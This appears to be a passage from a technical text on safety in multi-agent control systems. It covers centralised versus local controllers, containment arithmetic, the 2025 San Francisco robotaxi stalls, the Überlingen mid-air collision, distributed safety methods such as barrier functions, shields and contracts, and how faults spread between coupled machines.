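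The proof of the hardness result uses a tiling puzzle on a huge grid. The system shows each of two controllers one position in the grid, and each must name a tile for its position without knowing the other's. The controllers can always avoid a penalty only if they share a plan for the whole grid in which all neighbouring tiles match. Finding such a plan is as hard as solving the puzzle. The controllers may agree on everything beforehand, so the difficulty comes from acting on separate information. The result describes the worst case for exactly optimal plans, and many practical systems are much easier to plan for.

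### What the centre needs

A fully observed problem is easy to solve only relative to the size of its description, which includes every joint action. Ten robots with five actions each have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 joint actions. A computer that checks a million per second needs about ten seconds to check them all, but with twenty robots it needs about three years. Practical planners avoid listing every combination, for example by treating distant robots separately, but they then depend on correctly identifying which robots can affect one another.

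The centre also needs timely information. A cart moving at three cells per tick takes six cells to stop. If the centre's stop command takes effect two ticks late, the cart covers another six cells at full speed before it starts braking. The centre must therefore send the command when the cart is at least twelve cells from the crossing, or limit the cart's speed.

Finally, the centre needs the authority to command every part. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, consider this problem for software agents built on large language models. They distinguish three situations:

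- One organisation governs every agent and can impose rules on the whole system.
- Several organisations share an environment under agreed rules. Each governs its own agents, but none can control the whole system alone.
- Agents meet in an open environment, such as the public internet, where there is no central authority and common standards are voluntary.

An organisation can lose central control without changing anything itself. Reid and colleagues give the example of a system built to serve human customers, which comes to include an agent the organisation does not govern when a customer sends an AI agent instead. The same could happen in a warehouse if another company's delivery robot drives up to the crossing. The central controller can then choose only its own cart's action, and it can no longer safely choose Go unless it can rely on the robot to yield. An orchestrator of language-model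 agents has the same limit when some of the agents belong to someone else.

### How much containment a divided system needs

A centralised controller is a single point of failure. Suppose it fails with probability 0.0001 an hour, or about once every 10,000 hours, and each failure takes the whole system down. An engineer replaces it with twenty local controllers that each fail at the same rate, independently of one another. Together they produce about

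20 × 0.0001 = 0.002

local failures an hour, or one every 500 hours. What matters next is containment, the property that a local failure does not become a failure of the whole system. If the design contains a share *c* of local failures, the whole system fails about 0.002 × (1 − *c*) times an hour. This is lower than 0.0001 only if *c* is greater than 0.95.

| Local failures contained | Failures of the whole system per hour | Compared with one central controller |
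|---|---|---|
| None | 0.002 | 20 times as many |
| 90% | 0.0002 | Twice as many |
| 95% | 0.0001 | The same |
| 99% | 0.00002 | One fifth as many |

The containment threshold for *n* local controllers is 1 − 1/*n*, which rises as control is divided among more of them. A hundred controllers would need to contain more than 99% of their failures.

The calculation assumes that local and central controllers are equally reliable, that an uncontained local failure is as bad as a central one, and that a contained failure does no harm. It also leaves out accidents in which every controller works as designed but their choices conflict. Changing these assumptions can change the threshold. If local controllers are simpler and fail half as often, they need to contain only 90% of failures. If the central controller has a standby that takes over successfully nine times in ten, the threshold for the original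 local controllers rises to 99.5%.

Reid and colleagues point out that when an organisation runs many agents from one specification, a single flaw can appear identically in all of them. Suppose a tenth of each local controller's failures come from a bug in common software that disables all twenty at once. The bug then takes the system down 0.00001 times an hour, however well the design contains the separate failures, which now occur 0.0018 times an hour across the twenty controllers. The threshold is still 95%, because shared failures have replaced some of the separate ones. But even if the design contains every separate failure, the divided system is now only ten times less likely to fail than the centralised one.

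Local control compares less well with centralised control if it adds a new shared part. For example, the local controllers may need a radio network that fails 0.00005 times an hour, and each failure makes the whole system fail. They must then contain more than 97.5% of their own failures to do better than the centralised controller.

### San Francisco, 2025

A local controller can often contain a problem by stopping and requesting help from the centre, but only while the centre has time to answer. Waymo's driverless taxis choose their own movements and contact a remote team when they are uncertain. The team can advise a car on the safest action but does not drive it, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

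On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote team for confirmation before crossing. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage also caused a spike in confirmation requests. This created a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

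A queue like this can grow quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that a remote team can answer ten requests a minute. The team keeps up if eight arrive each minute, but if thirty arrive, the queue grows by twenty a minute. After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting, and the newest will wait an hour. A team large enough to help cars that run into trouble independently can therefore fall far behind when one event affects them all.

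SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, summarised evidence from a public hearing in March 2026, reporting more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis and at least 63 that people had to retrieve manually. Waymo had only about 1,000 cars in the city, so the larger figure probably counts stops, with some cars stopping more than once. This fits the nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes reported in *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026).

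The stalled cars delayed one ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and at least one caller waited 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

Outside experts first suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection. Waymo instead blamed the surge in requests, in its own account and at the hearing. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Waymo declined to tell the hearing how many remote operators it had per car, so outsiders cannot calculate how large a surge they could have handled.

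More operators might not have been enough to clear the road. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so particular cars might have had to move first. That is difficult to arrange if the system treats each car as independent. A remote team that answers one car at a time is centralised, but it doesn't use the main advantage of central control, the ability to choose a joint action for all the cars.

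Waymo used its central authority to pause the service, tell the fleet to pull over and bring the cars back to their depots in waves. The city had no such authority. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) describes how the mayor texted the locations of stalled cars to Waymo's chief executive. The company paused the service at 6 p.m., but the chief executive did not text that all the reported locations were clear until 8:24 p.m.

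Waymo has since begun sending its cars more information about power outages so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This moves some decisions from the centre back to the cars. It should shorten the queue, but it weakens a check that the company introduced as a precaution. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, calls instead for federal rules that would ensure backup remote operations after a catastrophic failure.

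### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo jet and a Tupolev 154 passenger jet were approaching the same point near Überlingen in southern Germany, both at about 36,000 feet. An air traffic controller in Zurich was responsible for both. Each aircraft also had TCAS, an onboard system that exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft. If two aircraft are at risk of colliding, it tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. The times below come from the official German investigation, *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), and from the US aviation regulator's account, *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*.

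| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:49 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports a TCAS descent, but the controller does not hear it |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. All 71 people on board died.

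The central layer had lost most of its backups that night. The controller was working alone while a colleague rested, and was switching between two workstations to handle a third aircraft that had arrived late. Maintenance work had disabled the visual collision warning and the direct telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe received a warning about the two aircraft more than two minutes before the collision and tried to phone Zurich eleven times, but could not get through.

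Either the controller or TCAS alone could still have prevented the accident. Simulations showed that the aircraft would have passed at a safe vertical distance if both crews had followed TCAS. The BFU also concluded that the controller's instruction would have averted the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The Boeing would then have stayed level while the Tupolev descended.

| Boeing follows | Tupolev follows | Joint action | Outcome |
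|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | Controller | Boeing level, Tupolev descends | No collision |
| TCAS | TCAS | Boeing descends, Tupolev climbs | No collision |
| TCAS | Controller | Both descend | Collision |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the conflict between the instructions, but the crew's rules did not clearly resolve it. The TCAS manufacturer's guide described the system as a backup to air traffic control, and the Tupolev's flight manual listed correctly following air traffic control's instructions among the most important ways to avoid a collision. The Boeing operator's training followed a US document with clear instructions for responding to TCAS. The international regulations were incomplete and partly contradictory.

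There had been a warning seventeen months earlier, when two Japan Airlines aircraft carrying 677 people nearly collided after a controller's instruction contradicted TCAS (Albright, 2012).

### Which instruction takes priority

When two layers can command the same vehicle, the designer needs a rule for which one prevails. Three months after the Überlingen collision, the BFU recommended that pilots obey TCAS even if a controller tells them to do something else, unless obeying would be too dangerous. In November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization changed its rules to give TCAS priority, according to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*.

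This order makes sense. TCAS issues a command only when other means of keeping aircraft apart have failed, and it coordinates the initial climb and descent commands between the two aircraft. The Zurich controller's radar picture updated only every 12 seconds, and he didn't know what TCAS had told the crews. Asking him to settle the conflict would have taken time the crews didn't have.

Giving TCAS priority over controllers still leaves two problems. A controller who doesn't know that TCAS has issued a command may keep giving contrary instructions, so the BFU also recommended automatically sending TCAS commands to controllers. Crews may also fail to follow the rule. In 2011, two aircraft near Bern came within 50 feet of each other vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally. One crew had begun to follow TCAS but then switched to the controller's instructions, according to a summary of the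 Swiss investigation that Squawk7777 (2013) posted on a pilots' forum.

Under a simple rule for the crossing, a cart's own collision sensor could change the central controller's Go to Wait, but the controller could never change that Wait back to Go. While both carts are standing still, their sensors don't need to coordinate, because Wait is safe whatever the other cart does. If the carts were moving too fast to stop and had to swerve, the sensors would have to coordinate which way each cart swerved, as TCAS coordinates avoidance manoeuvres for aircraft.

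The rule must also cover the case where the centre does not answer. A cart that waits forever can block an aisle, so the designer might set a time limit after which the carts use a fixed right of way. But cart A's limit may expire and A may start to cross under the fixed rule just as cart B receives a delayed Go from the centre. To prevent this, every central Go needs an expiry time, and the carts must not switch to the fixed rule until every outstanding Go has expired.

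## Local controllers with a guarantee for the whole

A cart that has lost contact with the central controller has only its own rule to follow. Several methods produce local rules that together guarantee the safety of the whole system. Their theorems have the same form: if every controller follows its rule, the system stays in the safe set. When one controller has a fault, that condition no longer holds. The effect on the system varies considerably between methods, and the theorems usually don't cover it.

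### Dividing a shared constraint

Suppose carts A and B face each other on a straight aisle, *g* metres apart, and the gap must never fall below 1 metre. Let *a* and *b* be the speeds at which A and B approach, with a negative number meaning retreat. The gap then changes at the rate

d*g*/d*t* = −(*a* + *b*).

A control barrier function turns the minimum gap into a limit on speed. Take *h* = *g*² − 1, which is zero at a gap of 1 metre and positive at larger gaps. The controllers may let *h* fall, but no faster than a fixed multiple of its current value. With a decay rate of 0.5 per second, the condition is

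d*h*/d*t* ≥ −0.5*h*.

The permitted rate of decrease shrinks to zero along with *h*, so *h* never becomes negative. Since d*h*/d*t* = 2*g* × d*g*/d*t* = −2*g*(*a* + *b*), the condition is the same as

*a* + *b* ≤ 0.5(*g*² − 1)/(2*g*).

At a gap of 3 metres the right-hand side is 0.5 × 8/6, so the carts may close at 0.667 m/s in total. A central controller could divide that total between them in any way. With separate controllers, each cart needs its own limit, so the designer assigns the carts fractions of the right-hand side that sum to one. With equal fractions, each cart may approach at up to 0.333 m/s. The two limits add up to the original condition, so it holds if both carts obey their limits.

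In *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, Mehmood, Roy and colleagues (2022) split the constraint between every pair of neighbouring agents in half like this, which avoids several rounds of messages. They acknowledge that the split can restrict the agents more than safety requires. For example, if B stands still to load, A could safely approach at 0.667 m/s, but its half of the constraint limits it to 0.333 m/s.

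Now suppose B's controller fails and B approaches at 1 m/s. The original condition requires *a* ≤ 0.667 − 1, so A must retreat at 0.333 m/s or faster. A's share requires only that it approach no faster than 0.333 m/s. This limit stays positive whenever the gap exceeds 1 metre, so it never requires A to retreat while retreating could still preserve the minimum gap. Even if A stops at once, which is more than its share requires, B reaches the minimum gap after two seconds. Beyond that point *h* is negative and A must retreat, but at a gap of half a metre the required speed is only 0.19 m/s, while B still approaches at 1 m/s.

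One remedy is for each agent to measure its neighbours' actual motion and compensate for it. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this with an extra variable for each constraint, which records how much room is left before the limit. The constraint then becomes an equation in which the constraint function plus the remaining room equals zero, and the states that satisfy it form a surface called the "constraint manifold". At each moment the controller keeps only the part of the proposed action that runs along the surface, and adds a correction for any motion it doesn't control, including that of other agents. If B approached at 1 m/s, A would have to be retreating at least that fast by the time the gap reached its limit.

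Guo and colleagues prove that if every agent starts on its own surface and uses this controller, the whole group stays safe. The proof needs several assumptions:

- Each agent's commands affect only its own motion.
- Each agent observes the positions and velocities of all its neighbours.
- A command that makes the required correction exists and is within the agent's physical limits.
- An agent never has more constraints at their limit than it has independent control inputs.

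The last of these is hard to satisfy. An agent that moves in a plane has two inputs, so three neighbours closing in at once can be too many. A cart in an aisle has only one input, forward or back, so the two constraints from B in front and a wall behind are already too many.

The method also depends on cooperation because the safety distance between two agents includes room for braking, which is calculated from the braking power of both. If one agent doesn't brake, that room is half what the other needs.

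In six simulated environments, between 98.58% and 99.87% of agents stayed safe for a whole run. Guo and colleagues attribute the remaining violations to differences between the simulation and the theorem: the simulation moves in discrete time steps, each agent considers only its nearest neighbours, too many constraints can reach their limits at the same time, and agents estimate their neighbours' motion imperfectly.

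The full system also has a learned planner that sets short-range targets for the controller. Without the planner, the same controller kept between 96.87% and 99.57% of agents safe. The theorem covers both versions, so the difference in safety suggests that the planner steered agents away from crowded situations where the assumptions fail. The planner also got more agents to their goals. In one task, where agents spread out to cover a set of targets, it raised the success rate from 49% to 87%.

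### Shares that change

Equal shares ignore circumstances. Lyu, Luo and Dolan (2023), in *Risk-aware Safe Control for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via Dynamic Responsibility Allocation*, recalculate them from the risk that each agent faces. The risk between two agents rises as they get closer or approach faster, with an allowance for uncertain motion based on the average of the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. An agent's total risk *R* is the sum over all the other agents. In a pair, A's share is

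*R*_B / (*R*_A + *R*_B),

and B's is *R*_A / (*R*_A + *R*_B), so the two always sum to one. The agent at greater risk gets the smaller share and therefore the tighter limit. If other traffic makes A's risk three times B's, A may approach at 0.167 m/s and B at 0.5 m/s.

The agents don't exchange messages, but each must observe the positions and velocities of all the others, and both agents in a pair must calculate the same values for their two risks. If each cart calculated that the other faced three times its own risk, each would take a share of three quarters, and their limits would total 1 m/s, 50% above the safe total. Even with perfect observations, the guarantee holds only at a chosen confidence level, because the motion is uncertain.

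Dynamic shares don't help A when B fails. The risk between two carts is the same for both, so if no other agents are nearby, their total risks are equal and the shares stay at one half however fast B is going. More generally, a positive share of a positive limit still allows an agent to approach and never requires it to retreat.

If the agents can communicate, they can trade their shares. In the simplest case, A's limit is 0.333 + *m* and B's is 0.333 − *m*, where the carts set *m* by exchanging messages. The two limits always add up to the same total, so any value of *m* is safe, and the carts can reach every split that a central controller could choose. If B is stationary, for example, they can raise *m* to 0.333 to give A all of B's share.

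Methods of this kind have usually assumed that the same agents can always communicate with each other. In *Distributed Safety-Critical Control of Multi-Agent Systems with Time-Varying Communication Topologies*, Cheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) instead model agents that can communicate only within a certain distance, so links appear and vanish as the agents move. Each change adds or removes some of the adjustable numbers, which could make an agent's limits change abruptly. To prevent this, they introduce a function that makes a link's effect change smoothly with distance as the link forms or breaks.

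The agents provably avoid collisions, stay connected as a network and reach their target region. The proof assumes that the shares adjust quickly and the agents move slowly, so the messages must settle before the agents have moved far. In this model, links also break only because of distance, so the guarantee does not cover a radio that fails at close range.

Trading shares makes some faults more dangerous. Suppose B has handed over its whole allowance and agreed to stand still, but then creeps forward at 0.333 m/s. This would have been harmless under fixed equal shares. With trading, A may be approaching at 0.667 m/s because of the agreement, and the carts would then close at 1 m/s.

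### Splitting a central shield

Some choices, such as Go or Wait, don't come in fractions. The designer can instead compute a central shield, which lists the safe joint actions in every state, and cut it into one local shield per agent. The difficulty is to satisfy the product condition without discarding more than necessary. The algorithm of Melcer and colleagues builds up the local lists one action at a time:

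1. Choose any safe joint action, and put each agent's part of it on that agent's list.
2. Take one agent and an action that isn't yet on its list. Work out every new joint action that the addition would make possible, given the other agents' current lists.
3. Add the action only if all those joint actions are safe, and if every agent could still work out the shield's next state from what it observes.
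4. Repeat for every remaining action of every agent.

At the crossing, the algorithm might start from (Wait, Wait). Adding Go to A's list makes (Go, Wait) possible, which is safe, so A gets both actions. Adding Go to B's list would then make (Wait, Go) and (Go, Go) possible, and the second is a collision, so B can only Wait. The algorithm gives the right of way to whichever agent it handles first, in this case A.

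Step 3 also checks whether the agents can keep track of the shield's state, which may depend on past events. Melcer and colleagues give an example in which each agent controls a water valve. The agents can see whether water is flowing through each valve but not whether the other valves are open. An open valve sometimes has no flow by chance, so an agent that sees no flow can't tell whether the valve is closed. If the shield's next state depends on whether the valve is closed, the agents' copies of the shield could end up in different states, so the algorithm rejects the action that causes the ambiguity.

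The measured loss was small. In a set of gridworlds, two agents with five actions each had 25 joint actions. The central shield allowed 23.30 of these on average, and the split shields allowed 22.07, about 5% fewer. In a second test, where the agents had momentum, the average fell from 21.67 to 20.81. These averages count all the shield's states equally, and in most of them the agents are too far apart to conflict, but at the crossing, splitting the shield removes one in three safe joint actions.

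Agents with split shields earned about as much reward as agents under the central shield, although on one map the average fell from 89 to 82, with wide variation between runs. The split shields mattered most when agents with momentum could see only their relative positions. From random starting points, unshielded agents committed about 116 violations in 100 test episodes. The shields calculated the agents' momentum from successive positions and prevented every violation.

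Someone must still compute the central shield first, and its size tends to grow exponentially with the number of agents. For just two agents, the shields had 71,130 states in the gridworlds and 170,348 in the momentum task before Melcer and colleagues removed duplicates and unreachable states. The shield is also only as reliable as its model of the world. The researchers went through several versions of their models, each with "subtle but serious bugs", before getting them right.

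If cart A has the right of way over cart B, faults in the two carts have different consequences. A's list contains both Go and Wait, so a fault that makes A choose the wrong one can't cause a collision as long as B still Waits. A fault in B's shield can cause one, because A may Go without checking for B. A designer who can't make every controller equally reliable should therefore give the right of way to the less reliable cart.

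### Promises that depend on one another

A contract allows more than a fixed right of way, because one agent's permissions can depend on what another has promised. But the reasoning can become circular if A is safe only if B keeps its promise, and B can keep it only if A does the same. Checking each agent separately might then prove nothing.

Brorholt and colleagues avoid the circle by ordering the agents. According to Adalat and colleagues, who regard this as the closest precedent to their own work, each agent may rely only on promises made by earlier agents. The first agent keeps its promise unaided, the second relies at most on the first, and so on. The agents also train in this order, so the behaviour of earlier agents has settled before later ones learn. If an agent breaks its promise, later agents that rely on it lose their guarantee, but earlier agents keep theirs.

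Some tasks have no suitable order. For example, when four carts occupy a loop of four cells, one in each, they can all move forward together, but none can move unless the one ahead moves at the same time. If each cart must guarantee that it will reach the next cell on every tick, the first cart in the order would have to meet its guarantee without relying on any other cart, which is impossible.

Checking the four carts separately would establish that each keeps its promise if the cart ahead does. All four statements are also true if every cart stands still and every promise is broken, so they don't show that the carts will move. Adalat and colleagues instead check the whole set of promises at once:

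1. Turn each promise into a monitor, a small automaton that enters a "bad" state as soon as the agent has broken the promise beyond repair.
2. Combine the state of the environment with the states of all the monitors, and discard every combined state in which a monitor is bad.
3. Discard any remaining state for which no suitable set of local lists exists. There must be one non-empty list per agent, and every combination of listed actions must lead only to states that remain.
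4. Repeat step 3 until nothing more disappears.
5. Accept the contract if the starting state has survived and the promises together imply the safety rule for the whole team.

At the start, no promise is broken and the system is in one of the surviving states. Step 3 ensured that whatever the agents choose from their lists, the next state also survives, so no promise is broken there either, and the same is true at every later step. Each agent relies only on the others having kept to their lists so far and doing so again on this step.

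For the four carts, the check starts with a full loop and gives each cart one permitted action, to move forward. The only possible joint action therefore moves every cart forward one cell. The loop is still full and all the promises still hold, so the contract passes.

The guarantee holds only if the model captures everything that matters to the promises and the safety rule. Each agent must also be able to work out its current list from its own observations and the identity of the contract in force, and all the agents must be using the same contract. During training, a program tries different certified contracts and favours those that have recently earned the most reward, but it switches only between episodes. An agent that missed a switch would be acting on different promises from its teammates.

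Adalat and colleagues tested the method in six environments. They automatically generated candidate contracts from short logical formulas and kept those that passed the check. The last column shows where local shields would exist without promises.

| Environment | Rule for the team | Contracts checked | Contracts certified | Do ordinary local shields exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car platoon | Each follower keeps a safe gap | 12,001 | 22 | Yes |
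| Trains on a single track | No train gets stuck in a deadlock | 4,097 | 337 | Yes |
| Joint lifting | No agent tries to lift an item that is too heavy for those present | 4,097 | 390 | Yes |
| Route laying | Nobody blocks a route reserved for another agent | 4,097 | 81 | No |
| Warehouse queue | No empty robot keeps blocking one that carries a requested shelf | 1,369 | 16 | No |
| Doors and pressure plates | The runner always has a way back until it reaches the goal | 2 | 1 | No |

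In route laying, agents leave a trail behind them on a small grid. One agent's route includes a reserved cell, but that agent can't keep a teammate off it. The teammate's own list can't express "stay off until the other agent has connected" unless the condition is part of a promise.

Where ordinary local shields exist, agents with contracts earned more reward than agents with those shields, and nearly as much as a shielded learner that controlled all the agents centrally. The contracts also provided local shields in the other three environments. The comparison is limited to three training runs per setting and at most three controlled agents per environment. Most of the rules concern blocking and wasted effort rather than physical harm, though the car platoon is the clearest exception.

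Adalat and colleagues also prove that if some certified contract permits the best safe plan, the best performance achievable under contracts equals the best that any safe controller could achieve. This result does not guarantee that a search over short formulas will find such a contract.

A contract gives agents more freedom by making them rely on one another, so a broken promise can do more damage. If an agent steps off its pressure plate, it may cut off the runner's way back. Permissions without promises avoid this danger by keeping the runner away from the doors. On the loop of carts, if one cart stops, the only action permitted to the cart behind is to drive into it.

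After a promise is broken, the local lists may not exist, because the method defines them only for the surviving states, which the system has just left. The designer has to specify separately what every agent should do next, such as stopping.

### A verified fallback for every agent

Mehmood and colleagues start from the Simplex architecture, an established design for a single controller. A capable but unverified controller normally runs the system, and a simpler controller with a safety proof takes over when the first one's next action might lead to an unrecoverable state. In the distributed version, every agent has its own unverified controller, its own fallback and its own switch between them.

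At each time step, the switch checks the action proposed by the unverified controller, assuming that every neighbour issues the worst possible command. If any barrier function could become negative before the next step, the fallback takes over. The switch returns control to the unverified controller only when several steps would be safe under worst-case commands from all agents, which prevents rapid switching.

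The fallback ignores the agent's task. From the actions that respect the agent's half of every shared constraint, it picks the one that raises the barrier functions fastest, with most weight on those closest to zero. Every neighbour either has passed its own worst-case check or is also using its fallback and keeping to its half. Either way, each pair of agents remains in a state from which it can recover, so by induction the whole group stays safe. The proof requires that all the agents use the architecture and update at the same moments, and that the fallback always has at least one permitted action.

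Mehmood and colleagues tested this on simulated flocks. The unverified controller followed the Reynolds model, in which each robot steers to keep its distance from its neighbours, stay near their centre and match their velocity. Without the fallback, some of the 15 robots got too close to each other during the first 42 seconds of the 50-second runs. With the fallback, no robots got too close in any of 100 runs, and the fallback was in control only 3.44% of the time.

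With 30 robots, the proof's last requirement sometimes failed because no acceleration satisfied the limits from several neighbours at once, a conflict like those Choi and colleagues found among air taxis. This happened in only about one in 5,000 of the states in which a fallback was in control, yet 27 of 100 runs had at least one collision. The researchers then added a second trigger, so that the fallback also takes over when the set of permitted accelerations becomes too small.

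| Minimum size of the permitted set | Runs with a collision | Fallback states with no permitted action | Time under fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 of 100 | 0.0196% | 4.79% |
| 15 | 1 of 100 | 0.0005% | 6.80% |
| 30 | 0 of 100 | 0% | 9.38% |

Switching early evidently works well in simulation, but the theorem still assumes that a permitted action exists. Zero collisions in 100 runs is also compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3%.

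If the unverified controller in one robot goes wrong, that robot's switch and fallback contain the fault. If the switch or fallback fails, the robot's neighbours can no longer rely on it to help avoid a collision. The flock's barrier function assumes that both robots in a pair can brake at full power. Two robots that meet head-on at their top speed of 2.5 close at a speed of 5. With a maximum acceleration of 5 each, they need 1.25 units of distance to stop closing if both brake. If one keeps coming, the other must reverse to match its speed, which takes 2.5 units. The worst-case check doesn't make up the difference, because it covers only the next tenth of a second.

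The fallback may still keep the working robot safe. It moves the robot towards safer states as quickly as the robot's limits allow, whereas a share of the constraint alone only caps how fast the robot approaches. In the aisle, such a fallback would make A back away from B as fast as it could. Whether that is fast enough depends on A's speed and the space behind it.

### Limits on average cost

Much of the work on safe reinforcement learning aims at a weaker property. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard approach, in which each unsafe event carries a cost and the learner maximises its expected reward while keeping its expected total cost below a limit. A constraint that must hold at every step is stricter and harder to learn, so engineers often enforce it with an external safety filter.

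A limit on the average number of collisions still allows some collisions. Suppose a cautious policy never collides and makes 10 deliveries per run, while a fast one collides in one run out of 50 and makes 14. If the limit is 0.01 collisions per run, the best mixture uses each policy half the time, which gives 12 deliveries per run and exactly reaches the limit. In a warehouse with 1,000 runs a day, this mixture would cause about ten collisions a day and still satisfy the constraint. For some harms even one violation is too many, as in Kushwaha and colleagues' example of a robot arm that permanently damages itself by exceeding its torque limit once.

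With several learners, even a limit on an average may be broken. Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026) point out in *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that agents that each manage their own constraint can together break a shared one. Suppose, for illustration, that two carts, A and B, cannot see each other and may collide on at most 1% of ticks. While B enters the crossing on 2% of ticks, A can enter on 50% and just meet the limit, since 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01. B can reason the same way about an A that enters on 2% of ticks. If both carts then move to 50%, they collide on 25% of ticks, 25 times the limit.

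Amaya-Corredor and colleagues address this with a system that learns to estimate, for each pair of agents, how much a joint action contributes to the task and how well it respects the constraint. The system multiplies the constraint value by λ and adds it to the task value, and the agents exchange messages to find a good joint action for the whole team. In an example from the paper, one action has a task value of 10 and a constraint value of −5, and another has 9 and −1. The agent picks the first action when λ is 0, but the second when λ is 0.5, because the totals are then 7.5 and 8.5.

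A multiplier penalises violations but does not forbid them. If the first action had a task value of 12 instead of 10, its total would be 9.5 and the agent would take it. This seems inconsistent with the paper's introduction, which lists collision avoidance among the constraints that "cannot be traded off against reward". Raising λ makes collisions rarer, but λ multiplies learned estimates of cost, which may be wrong in situations the agents have rarely encountered.

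In tests with up to ten agents, a single trained model achieved better trade-offs between task reward and constraint satisfaction than several established methods, which had to be retrained for each new trade-off. The paper's convergence proof assumes that an agent's next state depends only on its own current state and action, so a collision can lower the reward but cannot push, slow or disable any agent.

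These methods can reduce harm where engineers have no model good enough for a proof, but the limit applies only to the team as it was trained. If a fault changes how one agent behaves, the estimates that the other agents rely on are out of date. The other agents' policies don't explicitly forbid any action, so they may stay the same until someone measures the new costs and retrains the team.

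## How one controller's failure spreads through the physical system

The guarantees for local controllers depend on every controller following its rule. If one doesn't, the machines around it can be harmed even when their own controllers work perfectly, because machines push, block, heat and power one another.

### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes between "failure", "error" and "fault", which people often use interchangeably. A failure is the event in which a system stops delivering correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the known or presumed cause of the error.

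Suppose cart B's map gives the wrong length for one aisle. This fault stays dormant until B enters the aisle and overestimates its distance to the crossing. The overestimate is an error, and it becomes a failure if B rolls into the crossing before a floor marker corrects the distance.

B's failure can act on cart A as an external fault. Avižienis and colleagues point out that an external fault harms a system only if the system already has a vulnerability, meaning an internal fault that allows the external one to cause harm. Cart A has such a vulnerability if, for example, it is following B too closely to stop in time.

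Controller faults take several forms. In the table, A follows B along an aisle and both move at 2 m/s.

| Fault in B's controller | What the controller does | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Sends no commands | B's brakes lock, and A may run into it |
| Stuck | Repeats its last command | B keeps moving at 2 m/s when it should slow for a crossing |
| Delayed | Sends the right command late | With a half-second delay, B travels 1 m further before it brakes |
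| Wrong | Sends a plausible but incorrect command | B brakes in a clear aisle or turns into the wrong lane |

A stopped controller is the easiest to detect, because it no longer sends commands. A stuck one looks normal until conditions change, and one that sends wrong commands may look normal throughout. Designers therefore often make a controller shut down when it detects a problem in itself, but the shutdown can cause a collision. If B stops almost at once and A, following behind, can brake at only 1 m/s², A needs 2 metres to stop. It will hit B if it is 1 metre behind, but not if it is 5 metres behind.

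### Disturbances that go round a loop

Engineers call the physical process that a controller steers its "plant". Two plants are coupled if what happens in one disturbs the other. Suppose A and B carry a long shelf between them. If A swerves, the shelf pushes B sideways. B's controller corrects for the push, but B still swerves a little, and that pushes A.

The gain of each part is the largest ratio between the size of its response and the size of the disturbance that causes it, measured over the whole course of both. Let A's gain be 0.8 and B's 0.9. A disturbance that goes once round the loop returns at no more than 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 of its original size, then 0.72² on the next round, and so on. If an outside bump has size *d*, the total disturbance acting on A is at most

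*d*(1 + 0.72 + 0.72² + …) = *d*/(1 − 0.72) ≈ 3.6*d*.

This is the small-gain theorem, which George Zames proved in 1966. If two parts are stable on their own and their gains multiply to less than 1, the loop is stable too. A loop can meet these conditions and still amplify a bump considerably. If both gains rise by a tenth, their product rises to 0.87 and the bound more than doubles, to about 7.8.

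If A's gain is 1.2 and B's is 0.9, the product is 1.08 and the theorem no longer guarantees anything. Let *x* and *y* be the sideways deviations of A and B in centimetres, with

d*x*/d*t* = −*x* + 1.2*y* and d*y*/d*t* = −*y* + 0.9*x*.

Each cart is stable on its own, with its deviation shrinking by almost two thirds every second. When the carts push on each other, a pattern of swerving grows at √1.08 − 1 ≈ 0.039 per second, doubling about every 18 seconds.

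A product above 1 doesn't always mean instability, because gains don't include direction. If a swerve by B pushed A the opposite way, the 1.2 in the first equation would become −1.2, and the deviations would die out even though the gains were unchanged. The theorem is therefore a conservative test, and it is useful mainly because engineers can apply it without modelling either part in detail.

A fault in one subsystem can break the condition. If a worn damper raises B's gain from 0.9 to 1.3 in the original pair, the product becomes 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04, which exceeds 1. The guarantee for A then no longer holds, even though A itself has not changed.

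### Lines of vehicles

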